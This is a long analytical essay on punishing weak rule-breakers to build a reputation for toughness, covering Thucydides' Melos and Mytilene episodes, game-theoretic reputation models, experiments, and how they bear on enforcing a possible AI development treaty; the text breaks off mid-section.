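# Punishing weak violators to build a reputation for toughness: theory, evidence and AI agreements

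## What does it mean to make an example of a weak violator?

Exemplary punishment is punishment chosen mainly for its effect on onlookers rather than on the punished party. Teachers, employers, courts and states all use it. One variant, punishing a weak rule-breaker in the hope that a strong one takes note, appeals to any government that is afraid to confront the strong one.

Thucydides gives an early and unusually frank statement of the reasoning in *The Peloponnesian War*. Athens ruled an empire of subject cities, and in 416 BC it sent an army to Melos, a small Spartan colony that had stayed out of the empire. The Athenian envoys demanded submission and tribute. The Melians offered instead to stay neutral and be friends to Athens.

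The envoys turned this down because Melian hostility could hurt Athens less than Melian friendship, which would be "an argument to our subjects of our weakness". The envoys explained that when those subjects saw a city keep its independence, they did not think about right and wrong. They assumed either that the city was strong or that Athens was afraid of it. Melos was weaker than other islands, and this made its defiance more dangerous. Onlookers can suppose that a strong city holds out because it is too hard to conquer, but they have no such explanation for a weak one and may conclude that Athens is timid.

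The envoys' main claim was about what Athens's subjects would conclude if it spared Melos. They also said that Melian enmity would be evidence of Athenian power, but this seems the weaker argument, since nobody doubted that Athens could take a small island. The envoys worried about other independent islanders and subjects who already resented Athenian rule, but little about free cities on the mainland. They were not trying to impress Sparta, the one rival of comparable strength.

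The Melians replied that making an example of them would turn every neutral city into an enemy, because each would conclude that Athens would eventually attack it too. The envoys were not persuaded. After a siege the Melians surrendered, and the Athenians killed all the grown men they captured, sold the women and children into slavery and sent five hundred colonists to settle the island. Thucydides composed the speeches in his history himself, so the dialogue is better evidence of how a well-informed Athenian reasoned about punishment than of what the two sides said.

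Thucydides had already set out the opposing case in his account of how Athens dealt with Mytilene, eleven years before Melos. Unlike Melos, Mytilene was a privileged ally of Athens with its own navy, and the leading city of Lesbos. It revolted in 428 BC and asked Sparta for help. By his account, when it surrendered the next year, the Athenian assembly voted in anger to kill every adult man in the city and enslave the rest. It sent a ship with the order, but its members regretted the decision overnight and met again to reconsider.

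Cleon, who had carried the original motion, wanted to keep it because he thought the other allies needed "a striking example that the penalty of rebellion is death". He argued that, as things stood, any ally would revolt on the slightest pretext, since success brought freedom and failure brought nothing very terrible. Athens would then lose money and lives in each revolt and be left with a ruined town that could pay no revenue. He said that one such example would spare Athens many later wars. But he also conceded, against his own case, that Athens had already crushed other rebels in the neighbourhood and that their fate "was no lesson" to the Mytileneans.

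His opponent Diodotus made no plea for mercy. He said the only question was what served Athens, and he had three arguments that severity did not:

- People who break rules expect to get away with it. No city rebels unless it believes that its own resources or its allies will carry it through. Lawmakers had raised penalties step by step until they reached death, and people went on offending.
- A rebel city that expects the same fate whether it surrenders early or late will prepare better and hold out to the end. Athens would pay for the longer siege and inherit the ruins.
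- In most cities the common people favoured Athens and the wealthy few led the revolts. If Athens killed both alike, it would push the people into the rebels' arms.

Diodotus preferred to watch allies closely before they revolted, and to hold as few people responsible as possible afterwards. The assembly sided with him by a very narrow margin, and a second ship reached Mytilene just in time to stop the massacre. But on Cleon's motion the Athenians still executed just over a thousand men as ringleaders. They also tore down the city's walls, seized its fleet and took most of the island's land.

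Making an example of one state may deter the others, or it may persuade them to strike first. Mytilene's envoys had earlier described the second reaction when they asked Sparta for help. They said that Athens had led its stronger allies against the weaker ones first and left the strong until last, when they would have no friends to call on. Having seen those examples, they thought Athens was unlikely to spare them once it had the power, and they had been thinking about revolt since before the war. The envoys had every reason to present a grab for power as self-defence, so their word alone is weak evidence, but the Melians later predicted the same reaction.

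The political scientist Daniel Treisman, in *Rational Appeasement*, finds two traditions in these episodes. One, which he traces from Melos through Machiavelli to American strategy after 1945, holds that any concession erodes a state's reputation for toughness and invites further challenges. The other, in which he places Diodotus, accepts that giving way can sometimes be wise. Machiavelli belongs to both. He warned that a ruler who yields to a threat invites more demands, but he limited this to a ruler with one enemy and added that a ruler with several might do better to appease one of them.

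The Chinese proverb "kill the chicken to scare the monkey" now means making an example of somebody to deter others, according to Sinica's *Killing the chickens to warn the monkeys*, a column on the Chinese language. The column says the proverb has no clear source, but gives a legend in which trainers kill a chicken in front of a newly caught wild monkey before they start to tame it. In the Taipei Times (2016) version, a street performer's monkey would not do its tricks, so he bought a chicken and killed it in front of the monkey at the next performance. The monkey obeyed him from then on.

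In the performer's tale, the chicken is cheap, but the monkey is the man's living. A monkey that understood this would know that he could hardly afford to kill it. Powerful violators sometimes realize that a punisher has similar reasons to spare them. *No monkey business or else lose your head*, a report in the South China Morning Post, describes an article in the Chinese journal *Party and Government Forum* about an anti-corruption campaign that had fined, dismissed, jailed or even executed thousands of minor officials. Many senior officials were not deterred, so the article proposed reversing the proverb and "killing" a few monkeys, the senior officials. The article is commentary by people who had watched the method at work, not a measurement of corruption.

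### Terms

Call the state, coalition or treaty body that threatens or imposes a punishment the sender. The target is the state or firm that it punishes. An observer is a third party that watches the punishment and may be the next violator. At Melos the sender was Athens, the target was Melos and the observers were the restless islands. (Melos had broken no rule, and neither had the chicken. A modern sender can usually point to a real breach.)

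Sender cost is what the sender loses by punishing a given target, whether through lost trade, retaliation or lost supplies. It depends at least as much on who the target is as on what the target did, so the sender may lose far more by punishing one state than another for the same breach. A weak violator is a rule-breaker whose punishment would lose the sender little, and a major violator is one whose punishment would lose it a great deal. Size is only a rough guide to which is which, since a small country that is the sole supplier of a part the sender's factories need is a major violator.

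Resolve is the highest cost a sender is willing to bear to punish a violation. The sender punishes when the sender cost, *c*, is no greater than its resolve, *r*. A government that would give up $5 billion of trade to punish a breach, but not $50 billion, has a resolve between the two. Scholars of war often define resolve more narrowly, as how far a state will risk war to get what it wants. The broader definition suits economic punishment better, because the sender mostly risks money.

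Outsiders cannot see a sender's resolve directly, so they estimate it from how the sender has acted, and that estimate is its reputation for resolve. *Reputation as a Means of Deterrence and Compellence*, a column from Japan's National Institute for Defense Studies, also treats reputation as a collective perception that others form from an actor's past actions. It distinguishes reputation from likeability and ties it to particular traits, such as resolve and capability. The difference between those two traits matters a good deal when the target is weak. A great power that easily defeats a small one shows its capability, which onlookers probably never doubted, but they want to know how much it would be willing to lose.

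Reputation also depends on beliefs about beliefs. In the simplest account, one side stands firm and the other raises its estimate of that side's resolve. *Reputations for Resolve and Higher-Order Beliefs in Crisis Bargaining* adds that when a state comes to think its opponent is more resolved, it may lose some resolve itself, which may in turn embolden the opponent. A reputation can therefore reinforce itself, provided that the other side believes the initial show of firmness.

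Punishment can deter the party that suffers it from offending again, which criminologists call specific deterrence, or it can deter onlookers from offending at all, which they call general deterrence. A punishment can have one effect without the other. Athens, for example, left no Melians on the island to deter, so any deterrence it achieved there was general.

The other distinction is between an unusually harsh penalty and an unusually convenient target, since people call both "making an example." Cleon wanted a harsh penalty for Mytilene, which had rebelled and was under Athenian control, and the dispute was over how much to make it suffer. The envoys at Melos were defending the choice of a target that Athens could take without much risk. The harshness of a penalty affects how badly an observer expects to fare if the sender punishes it. The choice of target, if it affects anything, affects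 whether the observer expects to be punished at all, and a major power that feels sure of its immunity has no reason to care how harshly somebody else is punished. Diodotus recognized part of this when he said that rebels act on the hope of success. A sender can punish a weak violator severely, but the severity does not give a stronger observer more reason to expect punishment.

### Why economic sanctions create the temptation

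In Thucydides, states punish mostly with armies. Modern states more often use economic sanctions, which restrict trade, finance or aid. How much a sanction hurts the sender depends unusually closely on the target's importance, because two countries trade when both gain, and cutting off the trade hurts both. Suppose a state sells 1% of its exports to one rule-breaker and 20% to another. It would hardly notice cutting off the first. Cutting off the second would put much more pressure on the target, but it would also close factories at home, anger exporters and invite retaliation. The sanctions that would matter most, those against major trading partners, therefore tend to hurt the sender most.

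Meanwhile, voters or allies may want the government to respond. Punishing a weak violator lets it act firmly and publicly without much harm to its own interests, and tell itself that the major violator is watching. How often powerful states choose targets on this basis is an empirical question, which the political scientist Ketian Zhang has studied in the case of China.

The sanctions paradox is a different puzzle that is easily confused with this one. The political scientist Daniel Drezner argued that states are quickest to sanction their adversaries but get the least from them. Adversaries expect more disputes with each other, so the sender is willing to bear higher costs to avoid looking soft or letting its rival gain. The target concedes little because it fears that any concession will weaken its position in the next dispute. A sender threatens an ally only when sanctions would hurt the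 ally far more than itself, but the ally concedes more because it expects few future conflicts. Drezner's argument concerns reputation between the sender and the target, not what a third state learns from watching.

It also assumes that the sender wants a concession. Kim Richard Nossal's *International Sanctions as International Punishment* (1989) argues that much of the debate over whether sanctions "work" had overlooked the sender's intent to punish what it regards as wrongdoing. It distinguishes three purposes of punishment: to compel the target to stop, to prevent further wrongdoing by deterring the target or others, and to exact retribution because the target did wrong and deserves to suffer. Retribution succeeds as soon as the target feels the harm, whereas the other two can fail because they depend on what somebody does next.

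Nossal's main case was the American response to the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979. He found little sign that US officials expected sanctions to force a withdrawal, some evidence that they hoped to deter further Soviet moves, and many statements that Moscow must suffer for the invasion. Public statements are imperfect evidence of motive, and Nossal allowed that several purposes could have operated together. He was most sceptical that the United States was making an example of the Soviet Union to warn other countries. President Carter had responded inconsistently to other invasions that year, by Vietnam, China and Tanzania. Nossal also thought a superpower was such a special case that smaller states would hardly infer from its treatment how they would be treated. If he is right, punishing a small state may also fail to warn a superpower, which has at least as much reason to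 think that the treatment of small states doesn't apply to it.

His argument also makes exemplary punishment harder to identify. A government that sanctions a weak violator and leaves a major one alone may be trying to impress the major one. It may just as well be punishing a wrong where it can do so without much harm to itself, with no thought for the audience. The two policies can look identical to observers.

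Whatever the sender intends, the value of an example depends on what it shows and who sees it. Both would matter especially under a treaty limiting the development of advanced AI if only a few powerful states were capable of a serious breach, because the other members might depend on those states for trade, chips or security. Punishing a minor member would then have to convince a powerful government that it would be punished too, even though it knows this would hurt the sender far more. There might also be few other observers whose good behaviour could make the effort worthwhile.

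## How can punishing one violator deter the next?

The standard theory of how toughness deters comes from the economics of price wars. A firm with branches in many towns can sell at a loss in one of them to hurt a new rival. Many economists used to think this was irrational. The firm loses money too, and a rival who knows the low prices are temporary has little reason to leave. One reply was that the firm was making an example of the rival, so that potential rivals in other towns would see the price war and decide not to open, much as the Athenian envoys expected other islands to learn from Melos.

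*Reputation and Imperfect Information* (Kreps and Wilson, 1982) and its companion paper, *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1982), show when that reply is right.

### The chain-store paradox

Both pairs of economists started from a game that Reinhard Selten, a German economist, had published in 1978. A chain store operates in several towns. One town at a time, a potential rival decides whether to open a shop. If it opens, the chain either fights a price war, which costs both of them money, or shares the market. The chain does best if the rival stays away, less well if they share, and worst if they fight. Every rival sees what happened in the earlier towns, and everybody knows how many towns there are.

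The chain is the sender, a price war is the punishment, and the rivals who have yet to decide are the observers. The challenger is whichever rival decides next. It seems obvious that the sender should punish the first few challengers to scare off the rest.

Selten showed, by reasoning backwards from the last town, that fighting one challenger should not deter the next. If the last challenger opens, nobody is left to deter, so a price war would only cost the sender money. The sender therefore gives way, and the last challenger, knowing this, opens. Because the last challenger will open whatever the sender does in the second-last town, a price war there would deter nobody either, and the sender gives way there too. The same reasoning applies to each earlier town, so every challenger opens and the sender never fights.

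This holds even if the sender has fought every challenger so far. Milgrom and Roberts stress that the next challenger would still expect the sender to give way, because the sender's record doesn't affect what it stands to gain from now on. Selten himself found it implausible that people would behave this way, which is why economists call the result a paradox.

The argument depends on having a last challenger. If there is always another challenger, a threat to punish all of them can be credible without further assumptions. But the endless game also has many other equilibria (patterns of behaviour in which nobody gains by acting differently), so it can't be used on its own to predict whether deterrence will work.

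### How a small doubt restores deterrence

Kreps and Wilson kept the last challenger but dropped the assumption that everyone knows what the sender wants. In their version, challengers think there is a small probability, *p*, that the sender is resolute, meaning that it would rather punish than give way even with nobody watching. An irresolute sender would rather give way, and punishes only if this will deter a later challenger. Only the sender knows which kind it is, and *p* is its reputation.

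Suppose a challenger gains 1 if it breaks the rule unpunished, loses 1 if the sender punishes it, and gets 0 if it complies. The last challenger knows that only a resolute sender would punish it. If it thinks the sender is resolute with probability *p*, it expects to gain (1 − *p*) − *p*, or 1 − 2*p*, from a violation, so it complies only if *p* is at least 50%.

The second-last challenger has more to worry about, because an irresolute sender may now punish in order to impress the last one. If *p* is already above 50%, it certainly will, since a climbdown would throw away a reputation that is good enough to deter. If *p* is below 50%, neither of the simple answers works:

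- Suppose that irresolute senders always punished. Then a punishment would carry no information, *p* would stay below 50%, and the last challenger would violate anyway. The sender would have paid for nothing.
- Suppose that they never punished. Then a punishment would prove that the sender was resolute, and the last challenger would comply. An irresolute sender would therefore want to punish after all.

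So the irresolute sender punishes some of the time. If it does so with probability *q*, Bayes' rule gives its reputation after a punishment:

*p*′ = *p* / [*p* + (1 − *p*)*q*]

In equilibrium, *q* is set so that a punishment raises the sender's reputation to exactly 50%, where the last challenger is indifferent. This gives *q* = *p*/(1 − *p*). The total chance that the second-last challenger is punished for a violation, by either kind of sender, is then 2*p*. It complies if 2*p* is more than 50%, so *p* need only be above 25%.

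Bluffing doubles the chance of punishment and so halves the reputation that the sender needs. The cutoff halves again, for the same reason, with each additional challenger, to 12.5% with three left, about 6% with four and about 3% with five. With *n* challengers left, it is 0.5 to the power *n*. Even if challengers see only a one-in-a-thousand chance that the sender is resolute, they comply as long as at least ten of them remain.

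A resolute sender never gives way, so one climbdown reduces *p* to zero. Selten's argument then applies to the rest of the game, so every remaining challenger violates and goes unpunished.

Kreps and Wilson consider a case where *p* starts at 10%. With ten challengers, the first seven comply. The eighth is the first to violate, because 10% is below the 12.5% cutoff for three remaining challengers. An irresolute sender punishes it one time in three, so the overall chance of punishment is 40%. If the sender punishes, its reputation rises from 10% to 25%, which leaves the ninth challenger indifferent between complying and violating. A second punishment would raise it to 50%.

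Reputation changes in this way only near the end. While many challengers remain, resolute and irresolute senders would both punish a violation, so observers learn nothing from a punishment and *p* stays the same. Economists call this pooling. Early challengers comply because they expect punishment, and they would expect it just as much if the sender had never punished anyone. This fits poorly with the popular idea of making an example, in which observers are supposed to learn something from the punishment itself. In the early rounds, the sender punishes mainly because observers would learn a great deal if it backed down.

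Kreps and Wilson admit that they built the model so that a single failure to punish destroys a reputation for toughness. They add that "the power of reputation seems to be positively related to its fragility." If observers forgave the occasional lapse, an enforcer would have less reason to punish every violation, and observers would have less reason to expect punishment.

Punishment can deter even when every challenger knows that the sender is irresolute. If each is unsure whether the others know it, the sender may still punish to appear resolute, and a challenger that foresees this will comply. In Milgrom and Roberts's version, challengers suspect that the sender might be following a fixed rule, either to fight every time or to share every time, and the results are much the same.

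### What the sender must stand to gain

An irresolute sender will bluff only if deterrence is worth enough to it. In Kreps and Wilson's basic model, the sender loses 1 by punishing a violation and gains *a* by deterring one, where *a* is greater than 1. In the second-to-last round, a bluff can deter only one more challenger, so an irresolute sender would not bluff then if *a* were less than 1. Deterrence would still work in earlier rounds, while enough challengers remained for the sender to make up the loss by deterring several of them, but play near the end would become more complicated.

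The condition is stricter if the sender cares less about the future. Suppose it gives each round a fraction *d* of the weight of the previous one. Deterring everyone from the next round onwards is then worth *d*/(1 − *d*) times the value of one deterred violation, and the sender's loss from punishing once must be less than that. The limit is nine times the value of one deterred violation if *d* is 0.9, but only equal to that value if *d* is 0.5, perhaps because the government expects to lose office soon. A sender that does not meet this condition gives way at the first challenge unless it is resolute.

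Some challengers may be impossible to deter. Milgrom and Roberts allow for rivals with such poor alternatives that they would enter even if certain of a price war. A sender that wants to keep its reputation must keep punishing them, which offsets much of what it gains by deterring the others. With *d* at 0.9, their formula implies that the highest bearable cost falls from 9 to about 2.6 if a fifth of challengers cannot be deterred, and to about 0.8 if half cannot.

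A challenger may also have a reputation to protect. Kreps and Wilson analyse a sender that faces the same opponent repeatedly, where each side suspects that the other might never back down. As in a game of chicken, each side keeps fighting in the hope that the other will give in first, and both may take losses for a long time. Suppose that the sender gains twice as much from deterring a violation as it loses by punishing one, that the challenger's payoffs are as before, and that the sender's reputation is 10%. If the challenger also has a 10% chance of being undeterrable, an irresolute sender can expect about two thirds of what it would get from a challenger known to be deterrable. If that chance is above roughly 32%, the sender gains nothing from its reputation. A great power that expects many more disputes has reason to fight like this, unlike a small shop that decides only once whether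 to open.

### What if observers have other information?

In the 1982 models, observers learn about the sender only from how it responds to challenges. Dilmé and Kolb (2026), in *Entry Deterrence with Public Signals*, add public news about the sender in every round, whether or not anyone violates. For a government, this might be a leaked memo, a parliamentary vote or a public quarrel with its own exporters. Each item is unreliable, but on average the news points towards the truth, so an irresolute sender's reputation tends to decline gradually.

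The equilibrium has two reputation cutoffs in each round. A challenger violates if the sender's reputation is below the lower cutoff. If an irresolute sender's reputation is above the higher cutoff, it always punishes a violation. If its reputation is below the higher cutoff, it punishes just often enough that punishing raises its reputation to that cutoff. When challengers gain 1 or lose 1, as in the example above, the lower cutoff is always half the higher one. Both cutoffs rise as the end approaches, so deterrence is strongest early on, as in the older models.

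The difference appears when the game is very long. Without news, the challenger's cutoff falls towards zero as more rounds are added, so even a tiny reputation deters early challengers. Dilmé and Kolb call this full deterrence. With news, full deterrence happens only if the sender loses no more than a certain amount by punishing, and that amount stays finite however patient the sender is.

When an irresolute sender punishes a violator, its bluff works for a limited time. The punishment improves its reputation, but news then wears that reputation down until challengers violate again. For full deterrence, a very patient sender must lose no more from punishing than the value of one deterred violation multiplied by the number of quiet rounds it can expect before the next violation. Patience makes the sender care more about later rounds, but it does not make the bluff last longer. More informative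 news generally makes the bluff end sooner, though there are exceptions.

In the paper's worked example, the sender gains 1 from each deterred violation, loses 5 from each punishment and weights each round at 0.95 of the one before. Without news, it could bear a loss of up to 19 per punishment. The example then adds a noisy reading each round, with a standard deviation of 1.5, that averages 1 if the sender is resolute and 0 if it is not. Each reading is fairly weak evidence, but a loss of 5 is now too large for full deterrence. The paper's formulas put the limit for an extremely patient sender between about 2.1 and 4.9. Above the limit, a sender with a good enough reputation still deters for a while, but over a long enough game challengers violate in nearly every round if the sender is irresolute.

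The result depends on the game having a known last round. If the game never ends, an equilibrium with full deterrence exists no matter how informative the news is. Governments rarely know who their last challenger will be, so 4.9 is not a real-world estimate. But the reason patience fails to help seems likely to apply more widely, and it matters most when punishment would badly hurt the punisher. A democracy that would suffer badly from punishing a major trading partner usually debates it in public, where potential violators can follow the debate.

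### Laboratory tests

Real senders and challengers may not reason through all of this. Economists have therefore paid people to play the game.

*Experimental Tests of a Sequential Equilibrium Reputation Model* (Camerer and Weigelt, 1988) used a lending game with the same structure, in which borrowers could build a reputation for honesty. In each of eight rounds, a lender decided whether to make a loan, and the borrower decided whether to repay it. Most borrowers earned more by keeping the money, but each had a small, known chance of getting payoffs that made repayment the better choice. In theory, dishonest borrowers should repay in the early rounds to look honest, then default more and more often towards the end.

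After many repetitions, the subjects roughly followed this pattern, but borrowers repaid more often, and until later in the game, than predicted. Camerer and Weigelt could explain the gap by assuming that lenders arrived believing that a further 17% of borrowers would prefer to repay regardless of what the experimenters paid them. They called this belief a "homemade" prior.

Ochs and Neral (1992), in *The Sequential Equilibrium Theory of Reputation Building*, got similar results when they used the same payoffs. When they changed the borrowers' payoffs, behaviour changed systematically, but not in the direction the theory predicts. Homemade priors like those Camerer and Weigelt had proposed could not explain this either. This is a serious problem for using the theory to make quantitative predictions, because a model that fits one set of payoffs but not the next may have fitted the first by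 luck.

Jung, Kagel and Levin (1994) used the chain-store game itself in *On the Existence of Predatory Pricing*, with a single monopolist facing a series of different entrants over eight periods. Weak monopolists, who would have earned more in any one period by giving way, often fought all the early entrants. They did so even when the experimenters had not created any strong monopolists for them to imitate. Selten's argument predicts no fighting in that case, so the subjects either did not reason backwards or suspected that some of the others were tough by temperament. The results also contradicted several of Kreps and Wilson's more detailed predictions.

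In *The Effect of Repeated Play on Reputation Building*, the political scientists Tingley and Walter (2011) used those payoffs and had each defender face either four or eight entrants in turn. They recruited their subjects at Princeton University. Entrants knew that one defender in three was "committed", meaning that it earned more by fighting. An uncommitted defender earned 160 for giving way to a challenge and 70 for fighting it. Each entrant could see how the defender had responded to any earlier challenges. The instructions called the players first and second movers to avoid suggesting a conflict.

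Uncommitted defenders facing four entrants were just as likely to fight early as those facing eight, although the theory predicts that they should give way more often at the start because they have fewer people to deter. Defenders in general fought too little against early entrants and too much against later ones, when few entrants were left to deter. They fought more as they gained experience, but some kept playing poorly. Tingley and Walter suspect that some subjects didn't care much about maximizing their earnings and that others couldn't work out the strategy.

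But reputations did deter, since entrants who had seen a defender back down were significantly more likely to challenge than those who had not. This is the most useful laboratory finding for deterrence, and backing down is also where the theory makes its sharpest prediction. The experiments give less support to the idea that people adjust their toughness to the number of observers. Tingley and Walter also warn that undergraduates playing for modest sums may be a poor guide to what state leaders do.

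### From chain stores to states

Kreps and Wilson listed international diplomacy among the possible applications of their analysis, and political scientists soon applied it there. Alt, Calvert and Humes (1988), in *Reputation and Hegemonic Stability*, used a reputation model to formalize hegemonic stability theory, which holds that international economic order depends on one dominant state. In the theory's benevolent version, the dominant state maintains the order by itself for everyone's benefit, while in the coercive version it forces the others to contribute. Alt and colleagues argued that a single model, in which states of different sizes are unsure about one another, could account for both versions. It could also explain the limits of a hegemon's power, which they saw as a natural result of relying on reputation. Their example was OPEC, the oil exporters' organization.

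Treisman later applied the same logic to empires and great powers, and showed that it can fail when a fight uses up resources the sender needs to deter the next challenger.

Applying these models to states instead of shops raises a more basic difficulty. Kreps and Wilson suspected but did not prove that a theorist could get almost any result from this kind of game by choosing what the challengers are unsure about. In their own model, challengers are unsure whether the sender is the kind that punishes everybody. That assumption makes sense because the sender's payoffs are the same in every round. Milgrom and Roberts also give each sender a single cost of fighting in every market, and Dilmé and Kolb keep the cost fixed throughout. Tingley and Walter's uncommitted defenders gave up 90 points whenever they fought, whoever the entrant was.

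If every fight costs the same, a sender that is willing to fight once is willing to fight again, at least while enough observers remain. Equal costs are a reasonable simplification for a chain with similar branches in similar towns, but even firms can be selective about when they fight. The American Sugar Refining Company, which dominated its industry around 1900, started price wars only when they cost it relatively little. These price wars still strengthened its reputation as a willing predator, and their clearest effect was to let it buy new entrants and small refiners more cheaply.

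Those rivals could reasonably expect the same treatment, since they too could be fought at little loss. But a major trading partner that sees the sender punish a minor one can't tell from this whether the sender punishes all violators or only those it can do without.

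## What does a cheap punishment reveal about willingness to bear a costly one?

An example with invented numbers shows how much a major power can learn from watching a sender punish somebody weaker.

### Three targets at three prices

Suppose a sender's resolve lies between 0 and 100, and an observer thinks every value equally likely. The sender would lose 5 by punishing a weak violator, 40 by punishing a middling one and 60 by punishing a major one. The observer is a major power considering breaking the rule. It knows all three losses but not the sender's resolve.

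The major power gains 30 if it violates and goes unpunished, loses 20 if the sender punishes it, and gets 0 if it complies. If the chance of punishment is *x*, a violation is worth 30(1 − *x*) − 20*x*, or 30 − 50*x*. The major power therefore complies only if it thinks punishment is at least 60% likely. It initially puts the chance at 40%, because only a sender with a resolve of 60 or more would punish it, so it plans to violate.

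Now the sender punishes the weak violator. The major power can rule out any resolve below 5, which leaves the range from 5 to 100. Of those 95 points, 40 lie above 60, so its estimate rises to 40/95, or about 42%, and it still plans to violate. If the sender had spared the weak violator, the major power would have concluded that the sender's resolve was below 5, and its estimate would have dropped to zero.

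Punishing the middling violator reveals much more. It rules out any resolve below 40, so the estimate rises to 40/60, or about 67%. If nobody is bluffing, that is enough to deter the major power.

After seeing a cheap punishment, an observer should divide their first estimate of the chance that the sender would bear a costly one by the share of senders that would have carried out the cheap one. If that share is 95%, the estimate grows by only about a twentieth. This rule holds however observers think resolve is distributed. To raise the estimate from 40% to 60%, the sender needs to carry out a punishment that at most two thirds of senders would, which here means one that costs at least 33.3.

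The major power learns nothing more about a sender's resolve from seeing it punish additional weak violators. A sender with a resolve of 5 would punish ten weak violators as readily as one, so after the first punishment the major power already expects the other nine.

### Bluffing makes the expensive example less convincing

The sender may also punish because the major power is watching. Suppose that deterring the major power is worth 20 to every sender. Punishing the middling violator gives a sender with a resolve of 30 a benefit of 30 but a loss of 40. The sender would accept this net loss of 10 to gain the 20 from deterrence.

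If a punishment were certain to deter, every sender with a resolve of at least 20 would punish the middling violator. The punishment would then show only that resolve was above 20. The major power's estimate would be 40/80, or 50%, and it would violate after all. If a punishment never deterred, nobody would bluff, the estimate would be 67%, and the major power would comply. Neither outcome is stable, so the equilibrium lies between them, as it does in Kreps and Wilson's model:

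- Senders with a resolve of 33.3 or more punish the middling violator. Those between 33.3 and 40 are bluffing. The major power's estimate is 40/66.7, or exactly 60%, so it is indifferent between violating and complying.
- The major power holds back one time in three. The sender at 33.3 loses 6.7 by punishing, and a one-in-three chance of gaining 20 is worth the same 6.7, so it is indifferent too.

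Bluffing reduces the example's success rate from 100% to a third, and the rate falls further as the sender's prize grows. If deterrence were worth 40, the major power would hold back only one time in six. If it were worth 5, few senders would bluff, the estimate would stay just above 60%, and the example would always work. A sender that visibly has a lot to gain from impressing the major power will therefore find it harder to do so. With the prize at 20, an example would have to cost more than 53 to deter every time, nearly as much as punishing the major power itself.

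Nobody bluffs against the weak violator in this example, because even an estimate of 42% is too low to deter, so a bluffer would take a loss from punishing and gain nothing in return.

### Protecting a reputation and creating one

When the major power has less to gain from a violation, the cheap punishment can preserve deterrence without revealing anything about the sender's resolve. Suppose the major power would gain only 10 from an unpunished violation. It now holds back if punishment is at least one third likely, so its initial estimate of 40% is enough to deter it. But the sender can lose this reputation by sparing the weak violator, so even a sender with no resolve would accept a loss of 5 to keep a reputation worth 20. Every sender therefore punishes the weak violator, so the major power learns nothing from the punishment, keeps its estimate at 40% and complies.

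Punishing a weak violator can therefore protect a reputation for toughness but can hardly create one. A sender that already deters the major power should punish the weak violator, but doing so will not establish deterrence where it is missing. The Athenian envoys at Melos came close to this view.

The drop to zero is an exaggeration, because governments overlook small breaches for many reasons, such as doubtful evidence or a busy month. Suppose that every sender, whatever its resolve, has a 10% chance of sparing a weak violator for some unrelated reason. Then 14.5% of all senders spare it, and 4% of all senders spare it but would punish the major power. After seeing the weak violator spared, the major power's estimate that the sender would punish it falls by 12 points to 4/14.5, or about 28%. Punishing the weak violator would have raised the estimate by only 2 points. In the version where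 deterring the major power requires an estimate of at least a third, this fall is still enough to make deterrence fail.

A sender may even have good reason to wait. Levine and Ohanian (2024), in *When to Appease and When to Punish*, consider a challenger that makes a small attack and may follow it with a larger one. Some challengers want only the small prize. One of their examples is Turkey, which invaded Cyprus in 1974, met a negligible response, and never went on to attack Greece or the Greek part of the island. Waiting lets the defender find out which kind of challenger it faces.

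If the defender would lose a great deal by backing out of a commitment to punish the larger attack, ordinary challengers stay away entirely, and strong and weak defenders both ignore small attacks by the remaining challengers. For other parameter values, a strong defender punishes the small attack, while a weak one lets it pass and then suffers the larger one. Levine and Ohanian call appeasement a sign of strength in the first case. That seems too generous, because both kinds of defender behave alike and an onlooker can't tell them apart. Still, in the model, letting a small violation go need not ruin a defender whose threat against a large one is already credible.

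### Trust earned on small stakes

Economists have studied the same problem in relation to trust. Sobel (1985), in *A Theory of Credibility*, models someone who must decide whether to trust a person whose motives can be learned only from their actions. People become credible by being consistently reliable, but in some situations they gain by betraying the trust they have built. The natural time to do so is when the stakes are much larger than before. A cashier who hopes to steal $10,000 next month has a good reason to leave $20 in the till today, so a manager who finds the $20 still there has learned little about whether the cashier would steal $10,000.

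In *Starting small to communicate* (Atakan, Koçkesen and Kubilay, 2020), an adviser deals repeatedly with a decision-maker who may be secretly biased. A biased decision-maker who acts on the bias reveals it and gets no more useful advice, so they may imitate an unbiased one while bigger decisions lie ahead. If the possible bias is large and the decision-maker's initial reputation is poor, the best arrangement starts with small decisions and moves on to larger ones. A biased decision-maker might reveal the bias at each step, so each step that passes without this happening improves the decision-maker's reputation a little.

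Gradual escalation builds trust in this model because temptation grows along with the stakes. A sender could likewise punish a series of violators at rising cost, but in the three-target example only the costliest punishment matters. Whether the sender punishes all three targets, at costs of 5, 20 and 35, or only the last, it shows that its resolve is at least 35.

The example also assumes that resolve is the same for every violation. *International Reputation with Changing Resolve* (Sartori, 2016) allows for resolve that may differ between disputes because the government, the public mood or the issue has changed. In its model, a challenger twice offers a defender a share of something they both want, and each time the defender accepts or fights. A defender that was resolute in the first dispute is probably, but not certainly, resolute in the second.

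Suppose the prize is worth 100, and that fighting is worth 20 to an irresolute defender and 68 to a resolute one. The challenger can offer 68, which either kind accepts, and keep 32. Or it can offer 20, which an irresolute defender accepts, and keep 80, but a resolute defender will fight and leave the challenger with nothing. The higher offer is better for the challenger only if the defender is at least 60% likely to be resolute. Even a defender that proved its resolve last time gets the higher offer only if it is at least 60% likely to still be resolute.

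The three-target example gives a similar result. Suppose the sender's resolve carries over to the major case with some probability, and otherwise the major power returns to its original estimate of 40%. Even without bluffing, punishing the middling violator then deters the major power only if that probability is at least 75%.

Sartori finds that reputations for resolve form most easily when resolve is moderately persistent, rather than when it hardly ever changes. A defender gets such a reputation by refusing an offer that an irresolute defender would accept. An irresolute defender that expects to stay irresolute will badly need a false reputation later, so the challenger has to offer it more to give up the chance of one. If resolve is persistent enough, the challenger stops making offers that only an irresolute defender would accept.

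Fighting can also reveal nothing about a defender's resolve when both sides expect a much larger dispute later. A reputation may then be so valuable that an irresolute defender refuses every offer a resolute one would refuse. Sartori suggests that if American leaders were already anticipating crises in Europe when they fought in Korea, the war was unlikely to earn them a reputation for resolve. If the larger dispute comes as a surprise, the defender's reputation is more informative, because the defender acquired it before anybody had a special reason to fake it. A government that punishes a weak violator while everybody is waiting to see what it does about a major one may therefore do little to show its resolve.

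### When fighting uses up the means to fight again

A sender could choose a target that is harder to punish, but doing so may leave it less able to punish again. Suppose that punishing the middling violator leaves the sender with fewer trading partners or emptier stockpiles, so that punishing the major power would now require a resolve of 70 instead of 60. Only the top 30 of the 60 points of resolve above 40 are now high enough, so the major power estimates a 50% chance that the sender would punish it, and it violates even if nobody is bluffing.

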